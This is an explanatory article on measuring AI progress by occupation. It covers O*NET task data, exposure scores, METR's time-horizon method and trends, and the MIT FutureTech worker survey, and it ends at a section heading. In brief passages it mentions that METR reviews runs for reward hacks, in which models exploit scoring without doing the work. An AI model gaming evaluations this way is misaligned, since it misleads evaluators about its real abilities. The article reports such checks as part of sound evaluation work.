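# Measuring AI progress by occupation: task-based evaluations across job families

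## What it means to test AI by occupation

Testing AI by occupation means giving AI systems tasks from particular kinds of job and measuring how often their work meets a stated standard. The systems are mostly large language models, which produce text and code in response to written requests, and agents, which developers build by giving these models tools such as a web browser or a command line. For years researchers tested models mainly on exam questions, puzzles and programming problems. Since 2025 several groups have tested them on tasks involving leases, tax returns, budgets and reports, because many people want to know how much of a lawyer's, nurse's or bookkeeper's work AI can now do.

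No overall score can tell them. An overall score is an average, and it depends on the mix of work in the test as much as on the model. Take an invented model that succeeds on 90% of programming work and 30% of nursing paperwork, where success means that an experienced worker would accept the result without edits. It scores 78% on a test that is four-fifths programming and 42% on a test that is four-fifths nursing paperwork. Real gaps between fields are smaller than that but hardly trivial. When Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to judge AI output on text-based work, the share they found usable without edits ran from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. (The survey left out purely physical work, so nobody should read the second figure as a score for mending boilers.)

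### From job family to task instance

To test AI on legal work, researchers first have to decide what legal work consists of. Most take the answer from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. O\*NET sorts civilian work into 22 job families containing 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks, according to *A benchmark map of the US economy* by Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI. Some totals are higher because O\*NET's *Browse by Job Family* menu includes the military as a 23rd family, and the full classification has 1,016 occupational titles, only 923 of which have task data.

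Lawyer, for example, is one of seven occupations in the legal job family. A job is narrower than an occupation. It is one person's post at one employer, such as that of a property lawyer at a small firm who never goes to court. O\*NET lists 22 tasks for lawyers in general, including drafting wills, leases and contracts, advising clients on whether to sue, judging the probable outcome of a case from precedent, presenting evidence in court and supervising legal assistants.

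A model cannot attempt any of these tasks as written. "Prepare, draft, and review legal documents," for example, includes no client, facts or deadline. A task instance supplies such details. One instance might be to draft a three-year lease for a particular shop at a particular rent, under one state's law, with a clause that lets the tenant leave after a year. A lawyer and a model can both attempt this, and a third party can review both results. A task can have any number of instances, which might take anywhere from ten minutes to a week, so a score for a task is always an estimate from a sample.

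O\*NET also divides the tasks within an occupation into "core" and "supplemental." O\*NET's *Task Statements* defines a task as core if it has a relevance rating of at least 67% and a mean importance rating of at least 3 out of 5, and as supplemental otherwise. In a recent release, drafting documents is a core task for lawyers, but presenting evidence in court is supplemental.

The lists also go out of date. The U.S. Department of Labor adds new survey data to the database once a year, and O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* shows that each recent update refreshed the task ratings of 78 to 100 occupations. At that pace, updating all 923 occupations takes about a decade, which is a long time if AI is changing how people work.

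### Judging without testing

Economists were rating how much computers could affect occupations well before anyone tested models on occupational work at scale. These ratings produce exposure scores, which are judgements of how much AI could help with a task or an occupation.

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not, based on their O\*NET descriptions. They then trained a statistical classifier on nine O\*NET ratings, including manual dexterity, originality and negotiation, and used it to estimate the probability of computerisation for all 702 occupations in their data. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 held 47% of US employment, a much-quoted figure. Frey and Osborne tested whether the classifier could reproduce their own labels. It could, so their judgements were at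 least consistent with the O\*NET ratings, but they had no means of testing whether a machine could really do the work.

Ten years later Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, moved the question from whole occupations to tasks and defined it more precisely. They count a task as exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. Raters labeled each task E0 if it had no exposure, E1 if the model alone would save that much time, and E2 if it would do so only with additional software built around it. An occupation's main score is its share of E1 tasks plus half its share of E2 tasks. About 15% of all tasks were E1, and between 47% and 56% were either E1 or E2.

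The raters were the researchers themselves, experienced annotators who had worked for OpenAI, and GPT-4. The human raters knew language models well but, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, came from a narrow range of occupations. They mostly rated general activities without seeing which occupation each belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both casino cashiers and online merchants, whose work a chatbot would affect quite differently. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on direct exposure (E1) about 81% of the time. Each marked only about one task in seven as E1, so two raters guessing independently at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. Agreement was much better on scores for whole occupations, where errors on single tasks can cancel out.

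Exposure scores are cheap to produce, cover every occupation in the database, and can account for software that nobody has built yet. But no model performs the tasks, so there is no failure rate and no sample of output for a professional to inspect. The scores also stay the same when a better model appears unless somebody rates the tasks again. In *Self-building benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) call the conclusions "speculative" because they lack performance evidence. Past studies give some support to this criticism. Frey and Osborne counted creative work among the bottlenecks that would hold computers back for decades, but Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure rose with the importance of writing skill.

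Gan (2026) raises a different objection in *Execution and Evaluation*: the scores measure whether a machine can perform a task, but not what the human contributes to it. For example, O\*NET puts drafting a lease, which is execution, under the same task as deciding whether someone else's draft is safe to sign, which is evaluation.

### The steps of a performance evaluation

The alternative is to give models the work and examine what they produce. Doing this by occupation requires researchers to choose tasks, write instances of them, measure or estimate how long people take, run the models, grade the output and aggregate the grades. Studies differ at every step, and most of the disagreements between them come from one of these steps.

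Researchers usually discard most candidate tasks when they build a test. del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler began with 2,058 core tasks from business and finance, management, and computing, and kept 149, or 7%, because they wanted work that a model could do from text alone without tools. Mertens and colleagues included a wider range of tasks, but they also used GPT-4 to screen out those on which a language model would save less than 10% of the time. Performance tests therefore often depend on a judgement of exposure to decide which tasks to include.

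Professionals can write the task instances from their own experience, or a model can. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler used the cheaper method and had a model write practical exams. For a tax preparer, for example, the model would write the instructions, invent the client's papers, specify the answer format, and produce an answer key and a scoring script. They discarded any exam whose answer key still failed to earn full marks after several attempts.

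Whatever their source, most task instances are self-contained. They supply all the information needed, so completing them doesn't require asking a colleague or searching old files. Epoch AI, a research group, attributes this to the need to run evaluations quickly and often, which favours tidy, self-contained problems over the less orderly ones found in ordinary work. This is probably the hardest limitation to remove through better test design.

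Human time is how long a qualified person needs for the instance. Researchers can measure it by paying people to do the work and timing them, or they can ask people who know the work for an estimate. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, mostly measures it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires skilled contractors and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts, which for attempts of one hour and four hours is two hours. Like new hires, the contractors start each instance without knowing the project, and METR thinks its times are probably too long for someone who does. Measured times are also noisy. In an analysis of its own assumptions, METR (2026) found that correcting for the noise might lower the headline results for the best models by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

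METR runs each model in a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its successive steps. Each model attempts every instance six times, since a model that succeeds once may fail the next time. Reviewers then look for reward hacks, runs in which the model exploited the scoring without doing the work.

Researchers then grade the output. A script can check whether a program passes its tests, but no such script exists for a lease or a marketing plan, so experienced workers either rate the output on a scale or compare it with what a professional produced. Whatever the method, a success rate means little without the standard used, because the same output can meet one standard, such as "usable without edits", and fail another, such as "better than an average worker's".

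An occupation's overall score depends on how its tasks are weighted. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of a lawyer's drafting instances and 30% of the instances of advising clients. Equal weights give 55%. If the lawyer spends four hours advising for every hour of drafting, weighting by time gives 40%. Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, so for lawyers, drafting a contract counts twice as much as arguing a case. O\*NET's importance ratings could also serve as weights, but some tasks have no rating. Because of missing ratings, *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of how people configure AI agents, could keep only 17,951 of the 18,797 tasks and lost 26 occupations entirely.

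The share of working time that goes to a task differs from the length of one instance of it. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) adopts this distinction from earlier research at the AI company Anthropic. A lawyer who answers thirty client queries a week at ten minutes each spends five hours on them, more than on the single contract that takes an afternoon. Length per instance bears on how hard the work is for a model, while share of time bears on how much the task matters to the occupation.

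### Odds, log-odds and the success-duration curve

After grading, researchers have a list of successes and failures, with the time each task takes a human. Many summarise the list with a success-duration curve, which relates a model's chance of success on a task to that time.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 75% chance gives odds of 3, a 50% chance gives odds of 1, and a 20% chance gives odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, or about 1.1, 0 and −1.4 in these three cases. A straight line fitted to raw success rates will eventually predict a chance above 100% or below zero. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so researchers can fit a straight line to them and convert it back into percentages, which produces the S-shaped logistic curve.

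Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted such a curve to each of the models they tested at METR. With human time in doublings it reads:

log-odds of success = slope × log₂(time horizon ÷ human time)

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The time horizon is the human time, meaning how long a task takes a human, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. At that point the ratio in the first line is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the odds of success are one to one. The slope is how much the log-odds fall each time human time doubles.

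An invented model has a time horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, where success means passing an automatic check. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the one-hour horizon, so the log-odds are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which the second line converts to a 77% chance of success.

| Human time | Doublings from one hour | Log-odds | Odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −2 | 1.2 | 3.32 | 77% |
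| 30 minutes | −1 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 | −0.6 | 0.55 | 35% |
| 4 hours | 2 | −1.2 | 0.30 | 23% |

Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55. The curve also yields horizons at other levels of reliability. This model's 80% time horizon is about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. The 80% figure adds less information than it seems to, because a curve with only two parameters can't adjust its shape much to fit the data. METR (2026) warns that its 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent estimates for this reason.

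The slope matters as much as the horizon. A second model with the same one-hour horizon but a slope of 0.1 per doubling succeeds on 55% of 15-minute instances and 45% of four-hour ones, so length hardly affects its success rate. The slope's units also matter, because some researchers, including Mertens and colleagues, state it per tenfold increase in human time. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so a slope of 0.6 per doubling is the same as 2.0 per tenfold increase.

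On any such curve, a 35% chance of success at two hours is an average across two-hour instances, and the model's chance on a particular instance can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5, a 2025 model with a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, did on instances that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

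The straight line is also an assumption, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They allowed the line to curve and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. In the table, going from 15 to 30 minutes lowers the model's log-odds of success as much as going from two hours to four. On their data, going from 15 to 30 minutes would lower the log-odds by almost nothing.

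Researchers have combined these pieces in four main ways. METR times skilled people on software work and reports each model's time horizon. In the MIT FutureTech survey by Mertens and colleagues, experienced workers across the job families judge whether a manager would accept a model's output as is. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts judge a model's finished work against a professional's. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes GDPval as spanning 44 occupations in nine sectors. The Remote Labor Index and similar tests give agents an entire freelance project, or a simulated workplace, and measure whether they complete the job.

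## Task length as the yardstick: METR's time horizon and its extension to other domains

METR's argument for measuring AI in human time starts from the weaknesses of benchmark scores. A benchmark score is the percentage of a fixed set of test tasks that a model gets right. A model that gets 70% on one benchmark and 40% on another might be better at the first kind of work, or the first benchmark might just be easier. Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would score roughly zero on a test hard enough for a 2026 model, and the 2026 model would get nearly full marks on any test GPT-2 could half pass. Kwa and colleagues wrote that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear despite rapid progress on them, and proposed describing what models can do in terms of what people can do.

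Researchers can use human time to put very different tasks on one scale, from a question that takes a programmer three seconds to a bug that takes two days. Models go on the same scale because a time horizon is a length of human time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calls this the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive, though Cotra works at METR and is hardly neutral.

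The unit also makes a trend visible. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, conceded that any particular model's horizon is imprecise but argued that this matters less than people think. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so whether GPT-2's was half a second or three seconds makes little difference to the rate of growth.

A time horizon describes how hard the work is, though people often mistake it for the length of time an AI can work unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Combining short tasks also doesn't make a long one. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out and finish in an hour. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone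 who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

### How METR measures a horizon

The method first requires a set of tasks ranging from trivial to very long. The original suite had 170, from three sources: HCAST, a collection of software tasks of widely varying length; RE-Bench, a small set of long machine-learning research problems; and 66 very short tasks that METR wrote. The shortest took people about a second and the longest about 16 hours. The very short tasks were included to measure older models, which could not complete longer ones. All the tasks are self-contained, and a program scores them, so "success" means passing an automatic check.

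METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private because models learn from text on the internet and might reproduce a published solution. Excluding the public tasks has little effect on most models' time horizons. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that it lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, by 40%, mainly because of the model's high scores on RE-Bench.

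METR then times human contractors on the tasks. The contractors work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR ignores failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. Where nobody finished a task, METR relies on an expert's estimate or on the time somebody took while checking that the task worked.

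METR then tries each new model on a small development set, where staff choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability, such as a tool that the model can't call properly. Next, they run the model six times on each task in a separate test set, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. They use language models, keyword searches and human readers to find runs in which the model may have cheated, and several human reviewers check those runs and settle the final scores. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes one to two weeks because software breaks and tasks need repair.

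METR then fits the success-duration curve and reads off the 50% and 80% horizons. To estimate how much the horizons depend on the particular tasks, it randomly resamples the tasks and runs many times, refits the curve each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the end of 2025, the original suite gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January post described having "no idea" whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half. The choice of curve adds further uncertainty, since METR found that other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and can double the 80% horizons.

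The last step is the trend. METR takes the models that set a record when they came out, plots the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line. A straight line on such a plot means exponential growth:

time horizon = starting horizon × 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time)

The time horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

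The trend is robust to errors that would make a single horizon inaccurate. If METR's contractors all worked half as fast as they should, every human time would be twice as long as it should be, and so would every horizon. The trend line would move up, but its slope would stay the same. ErnestScribbler's recalculation supports this, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. An error that grew with task length would distort the trend more, which is a real concern because METR has mostly estimated the human times for the longest tasks and measured them for the shorter ones. In its January post, METR estimates that even such an error would barely affect the long-run trend, because the trend rests on tasks whose lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000. However, the error could make the 2025 speed-up look larger or smaller than it was.

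### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, the best model Kwa and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. If the long-run trend continued, they would reach one month of human work, or 167 working hours, in 2030.

METR checked the result against SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from public software projects for which other people had already estimated how long a human would take. Growth was again exponential, but METR's *Measuring AI ability to complete long tasks* gives a doubling time of under three months, less than half the headline figure. So even within programming, the doubling time depended a good deal on which tasks METR used and who estimated their length.

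The same problem came up when METR enlarged its own suite in January 2026. The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised the wording or human completion time of 53 more, often because a task had been confusing or easy to cheat on. It also switched the software it uses to run the tests, which made only a small difference. It then remeasured 14 of its 33 models. The figures below are METR's time horizons, in minutes, for six of them.

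| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Nearly all of the new figures lie within the old confidence intervals, so no single row is alarming. The pattern is more interesting. The old models went down and the recent ones went up, which makes the line steeper. For models released since 2023 the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024 it fell from 109 days to 89. The models had not changed at all. METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of updating the pool without rigid rules for selecting tasks. (The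 doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not tested the oldest models again and reused their old scores.)

By then the suite was running out of hard tasks. The additions had raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. In February it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model succeeds on nearly every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond most of the data, so small chance differences in the results can change the estimate a lot. From May 2026, METR's results page carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

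The obvious remedy is longer tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) set out the need for them, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. That estimate excludes the cost of writing the tasks. The cost also rises as models improve, because every doubling of the time horizon doubles the hours METR has to pay for.

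*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, 2026, reports results from a new and harder suite. It puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The 27 hours can't be compared directly with February's 12, because the tasks are different. The doubling time has better support. The January post says that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, which works out at one doubling every three and a half months. Forecasters have had trouble keeping up. In January Cotra's median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, already above the long-run trend, but by early March Cotra thought the forecasts for software were much too conservative.

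On the coding and optimisation tasks in the new suite, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. This makes time horizons harder to measure, because a time horizon is the point, measured in human time, where models begin to fail at tasks people can finish. METR can locate that point only while it can still find and afford such tasks.

### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also includes tasks that no program can score. METR chose two examples relevant to automating AI research, since its main concern is whether AI systems could speed up their own development. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that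 METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models graded the arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues find, however, that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

These are only two kinds of work, and in the first, METR's own staff judged attempts at something they do for a living. Still, the results differ sharply from those for coding. Designing an evaluation is closer to much professional work than fixing a bug is, because the person has to decide what is worth doing before doing it, and a colleague has to read the result to judge its quality.

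One plausible reason for the gap is that developers improve their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This is easy to set up when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a recent speed-up on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that work which is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. If so, a doubling time of 3.6 months describes only checkable software work, and applying it to the work of a lawyer or a personnel manager would be a guess.

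### The cross-domain study of July 2025

In July 2025, METR published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which tried to find out how far the trend extends beyond software. It reuses nine existing benchmarks rather than running new experiments in every field, which would have been very expensive. Each benchmark needed public scores for many leading models and some estimate of how long its tasks take people. Together they cover science questions, mathematics contests, programming, operating a computer through its screen, video and self-driving.

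METR improvised some of its estimates of how long tasks take people. For the AIME, an American mathematics contest with 15 questions in three hours, it assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest and divided the three hours accordingly. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa built a small app and timed himself. For OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can operate desktop programs, METR used the length of recorded demonstrations. It also divided these times by the share of people who succeeded, to account for the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. People completed 72% of OSWorld's tasks, so a ten-minute demonstration counts as a task of about 14 minutes.

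Multiple-choice tests needed a further correction. A model that knows nothing will still get a quarter of four-option questions right, and the ordinary curve would mistake this for ability. METR therefore added a term for guessing. With c as the share that a guesser would get right, the curve takes the standard form:

chance of success = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

With four answer options, c is 0.25, so a model gets 62.5% of questions right when their length equals its time horizon. It gets 50% right by ability and another 12.5% by guessing.

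The larger difficulty was that most benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which cannot determine both the horizon and the slope. Where scores existed for single tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR chose the horizon and slope that made the observed scores most likely. It left out of the main analysis any benchmark where human time barely predicted success. Where it had only the overall score, it assumed a slope of 0.6 per doubling, about the average on its own software tasks, and found the horizon at which the curve would predict that score.

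Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks, and a model passes the automatic check on 62% of them. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, a two-hour horizon predicts success rates of 86%, 65% and 35% on the three groups. These rates average 62%, which matches the model's score, so its horizon is two hours.

The assumed slope makes little difference here. If the true slope were 1.2 per doubling, the same score would imply a horizon of about an hour and 40 minutes. But if the model passed 95% of the tasks, a slope of 0.6 would give a horizon of about 48 hours, and a slope of 1.2 would give about 12 hours. METR warns of large errors when a horizon lies far from the typical task length, and it found one on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The true slope there is much steeper than 0.6 per doubling, so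 the shortcut exaggerated the best models' lead. On METR's own suite, where the full data were available for comparison, the shortcut usually came within 25% of the proper estimate and was always within a factor of two.

Apart from some outliers, the results clustered together. Science questions, mathematics contests and programming all had horizons between 50 minutes and somewhat over 200, doubling every two to six months. METR's software tasks were in the middle of this range, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months. This is evidence against the reasonable suspicion that METR had picked an unusual field.

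Horizons on two tests of computer use, OSWorld and the website-based WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter than in the cluster. They were growing at a similar rate, though, and METR put computer use about two years behind. This fits a fiftyfold gap, which is between five and six doublings and would take just under two years to close at four months per doubling. One suggested cause is inaccurate mouse clicks, which OSWorld's developers had found caused 75% of the failures they examined. METR doubts that this explains the WebArena results, because agents there could read the structure of the page directly and still did badly.

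Self-driving improved much more slowly. METR used a different method for Tesla's driving software, measuring the average time between failures because that is already a sensible measure for a car. It found about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. METR could not get a usable horizon for video, because models did nearly as well on long videos as on short ones. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any field METR examined.

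These figures are for models from early and mid-2025, and the horizons are long out of date. If the horizon for computer use was about two minutes in March 2025 and kept doubling every four months, it would have reached about an hour by November 2026, but this extrapolation is no substitute for a measurement. The ratios between fields may have held up better. METR's January 2026 post still gives a ratio of 40 to 100 for computer use, and puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

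METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The study supports that expectation, but it can't place any occupation within the range because its domains are not job families. Answering multiple-choice science questions is not an occupation, and using a computer is only part of nearly every office job. METR also suspects that its sample of benchmarks overstates AI's abilities. Benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train for, and researchers may tend to build them in domains where they expect progress soon. Computer use was the only domain with very short horizons, so METR could not tell whether other domains where AI is weak would catch up or stagnate.

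### How much of a job a horizon covers

METR has repeatedly had to explain that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean a model can replace eight hours of work by a professional who already knows the code, the client and past budget discussions. The horizon is based on how long tasks take METR's contractors, who start each task without that context.

The tasks are also cleaner than most work. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in their suite, and METR later found a substantial drop in performance when people judged the output as a whole. Most jobs also require dealing with other people, but no task in the original suite involved a back-and-forth with a person. This matters more as horizons lengthen, because people rarely spend three months on something without consulting anyone. It is unclear whether a three-month horizon would describe an AI that could do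 the project with a manager's usual feedback or one that could do it alone, and METR's tasks can't distinguish between them.

A 50% success threshold is convenient for measurement but too low for tasks such as administering drugs. METR acknowledges that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. It does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faults among them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

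The widest gap is in coverage. METR's suite consists mainly of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which make up only part of one of the 22 job families. The cross-domain study adds several skills but hardly any occupations. METR notes in the study that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that their key skills are mostly missing from its benchmarks. A larger budget for contractors would not be enough to fill the gap. METR could time a nurse calming a frightened patient, or a manager deciding which of two projects to drop, but it has no program that could score the result.

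## Success rates in 22 job families: the MIT FutureTech worker survey

Someone who writes training plans for a living can usually tell whether one is good enough to use, which no program can do. Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech therefore asked thousands of workers to rate AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. They collected 60,845 ratings across all 22 civilian job families.

The main argument for this approach is its breadth. METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly from part of one job family, while the survey covers 6,648 O\*NET tasks. Workers in every family use the same rating scale, so the results for legal and clerical work are at least roughly comparable. Because a person judges the finished answer, the researchers can also include tasks with no single right answer, which make up most office work.

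The team also describes two ways AI progress could reach workers. In a "crashing wave," new models suddenly succeed at a narrow set of tasks that earlier models nearly always failed, while performance on other tasks hardly changes. In a "rising tide," each new generation gets somewhat better at nearly everything. In *How will AI automation hit*, an article for MIT's Sloan School of Management, Murray quotes Mertens comparing the two to standing on a beach, where a wave knocks over a few people but a tide rises around everyone.

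The two patterns differ in the slope of the curve relating success rate to task duration. When a better model shifts a steep curve towards longer tasks, success rises sharply on tasks near the old limit and barely changes on the rest. A flat curve rises by about the same amount for short and long tasks.

### How the survey works

The researchers started with 18,786 O\*NET tasks. They had GPT-4 estimate how much time a text-only language model would save an average worker on each one, and kept the 11,768 tasks (63%) where the estimate was above 10%. This threshold is lower than the 50% that Eloundou and colleagues used, so the survey includes many tasks that only partly involve writing.

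GPT-5 then wrote six instances of each task, each in about 150 words or fewer. It checked that each instance covered a meaningful part of the task, needed only a written answer and was self-contained. If an instance failed, GPT-5 tried again, up to ten times. It did not produce enough valid instances for 232 tasks, which left 11,536 tasks. By July 2026, workers had rated answers for 58% of those.

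In one of the shortest instances, restaurant staff have to work out three separate bills for a party of five after the till has failed. The bills involve different tax rates for food and alcohol, half-price starters, a free plate of nachos and a gift card, and the task takes a person about five minutes. In one of the longest, a training specialist has to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees and a budget of $150,000, a task that takes about a week.

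The answers came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, from the small Llama 2 7B to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Every model got the same prompt, with default settings and a limit of 700 words, which is short for a task that takes a week. The researchers doubt that the limit mattered much, since 84% of answers were under 600 words. But the prompt also told models to be shorter where possible, so the short answers may only reflect that instruction.

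The raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. They had to live in the United States and have at least six months' experience in the occupation whose tasks they rated. Each rater chose a task from a list for that occupation and got a specific instance of it. Raters who did not find the instance clear, realistic and representative got a different one. They then rated answers from five models, without knowing that AI had written them.

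The main question was how a manager would rate the answer on a scale from 1 to 9. Scores of 1 to 3 mean the answer is not useful, and scores of 4 to 6 mean it is useful after editing. Scores of 7 to 9 mean it needs no edits, with 7 being minimally sufficient, 8 as good as an average worker's answer, and 9 better than that. Unless stated otherwise, "success" below means a score of at least 7.

Workers also estimated how long each instance would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and the middle 80% ranged from half an hour to 25 hours. Each estimate is one worker's guess, usually made after reading the AI's answers, whereas METR times people doing the work.

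The researchers discarded about 43% of the raw data and collected replacements, because workers had failed more than one of four attention checks, given nearly every answer the same score, estimated implausible times, contradicted themselves or rushed through the pages. In the final data, two-fifths of the ratings come from workers who failed one attention check, but these ratings give almost the same curve as the rest. Most workers' experience is self-reported, but the team could verify it for some and found no meaningful difference between their answers and the others'.

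Using language models as raters would have made the survey cheaper. Lyu and Thompson, who also worked on the survey, tested this approach in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) on 4,501 answers that workers had already rated. Workers found 61.1% of them usable without edits. Across 33 AI rater set-ups, the share ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. The choice of AI rater would therefore have affected the results far more than the choice of job family, so the case for paying people looks strong.

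### What workers accepted

Across all models and tasks, workers rated 60% of answers at least minimally sufficient. They judged 49.7% to be at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% to be better. These averages include some old and very small models, so they understate what the best models of 2025 could do.

Some of the failures are simple arithmetic errors. In the restaurant instance, a $12 plate of calamari is half price and split between two of the bills, so each should include $3, but a poor answer charged $6 on both. Other failures are more about presentation. One instance asks for a hotel's weekend staff roster within a limit of 760 working hours. The shifts in the poor answer total only 402 hours, but the answer just stated that the limit was met, and the worker found the roster confusing. The good answer listed the hours for every shift. A manager would probably prefer it too,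 so the ratings capture a difference in presentation that an automatic check of the total would miss.

Nobody in the survey rated human work, so we can't tell how often a colleague's answer would have scored 7 or more. The "average worker" is whoever each rater had in mind. That worker's rate would surely be less than 100%, which makes the 60% figure harder to interpret than it looks.

The percentages also don't measure how much of its work a company could hand over to AI now, and Murray quotes Mertens warning against reading them that way. The instances are self-contained, whereas in a real office somebody has to find the information, and may not be allowed to share it. Mertens and colleagues left out the cost of setting up and running the AI.

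The most striking result is how little length matters. When human time increases tenfold, the log-odds of success fall by only 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points from a starting point of 60%. The fitted curve gives these success rates:

| Human time | Answers usable without edits |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 63% |
| 4 hours | 59% |
| 8 hours | 57% |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI progress on text-based work is gradual and broad, a pattern they call a "rising tide." METR's curves for software work are much steeper, probably because the tasks differ in kind.

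A flat curve also makes the time horizon a poor measure. On the curve above, success falls to 50% at roughly 100 hours. If slightly more generous raters raised success by two or three percentage points at every length, that figure would more than double. In the first version of the survey, Mertens and colleagues estimated that the best models of spring 2024 had a time horizon of about three hours if success meant "minimally sufficient," but only nine minutes if it meant "average quality," one step higher on the nine-point scale. The success rate at a given length is much more stable, which is a good reason to report it for work of this kind.

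### Results by job family

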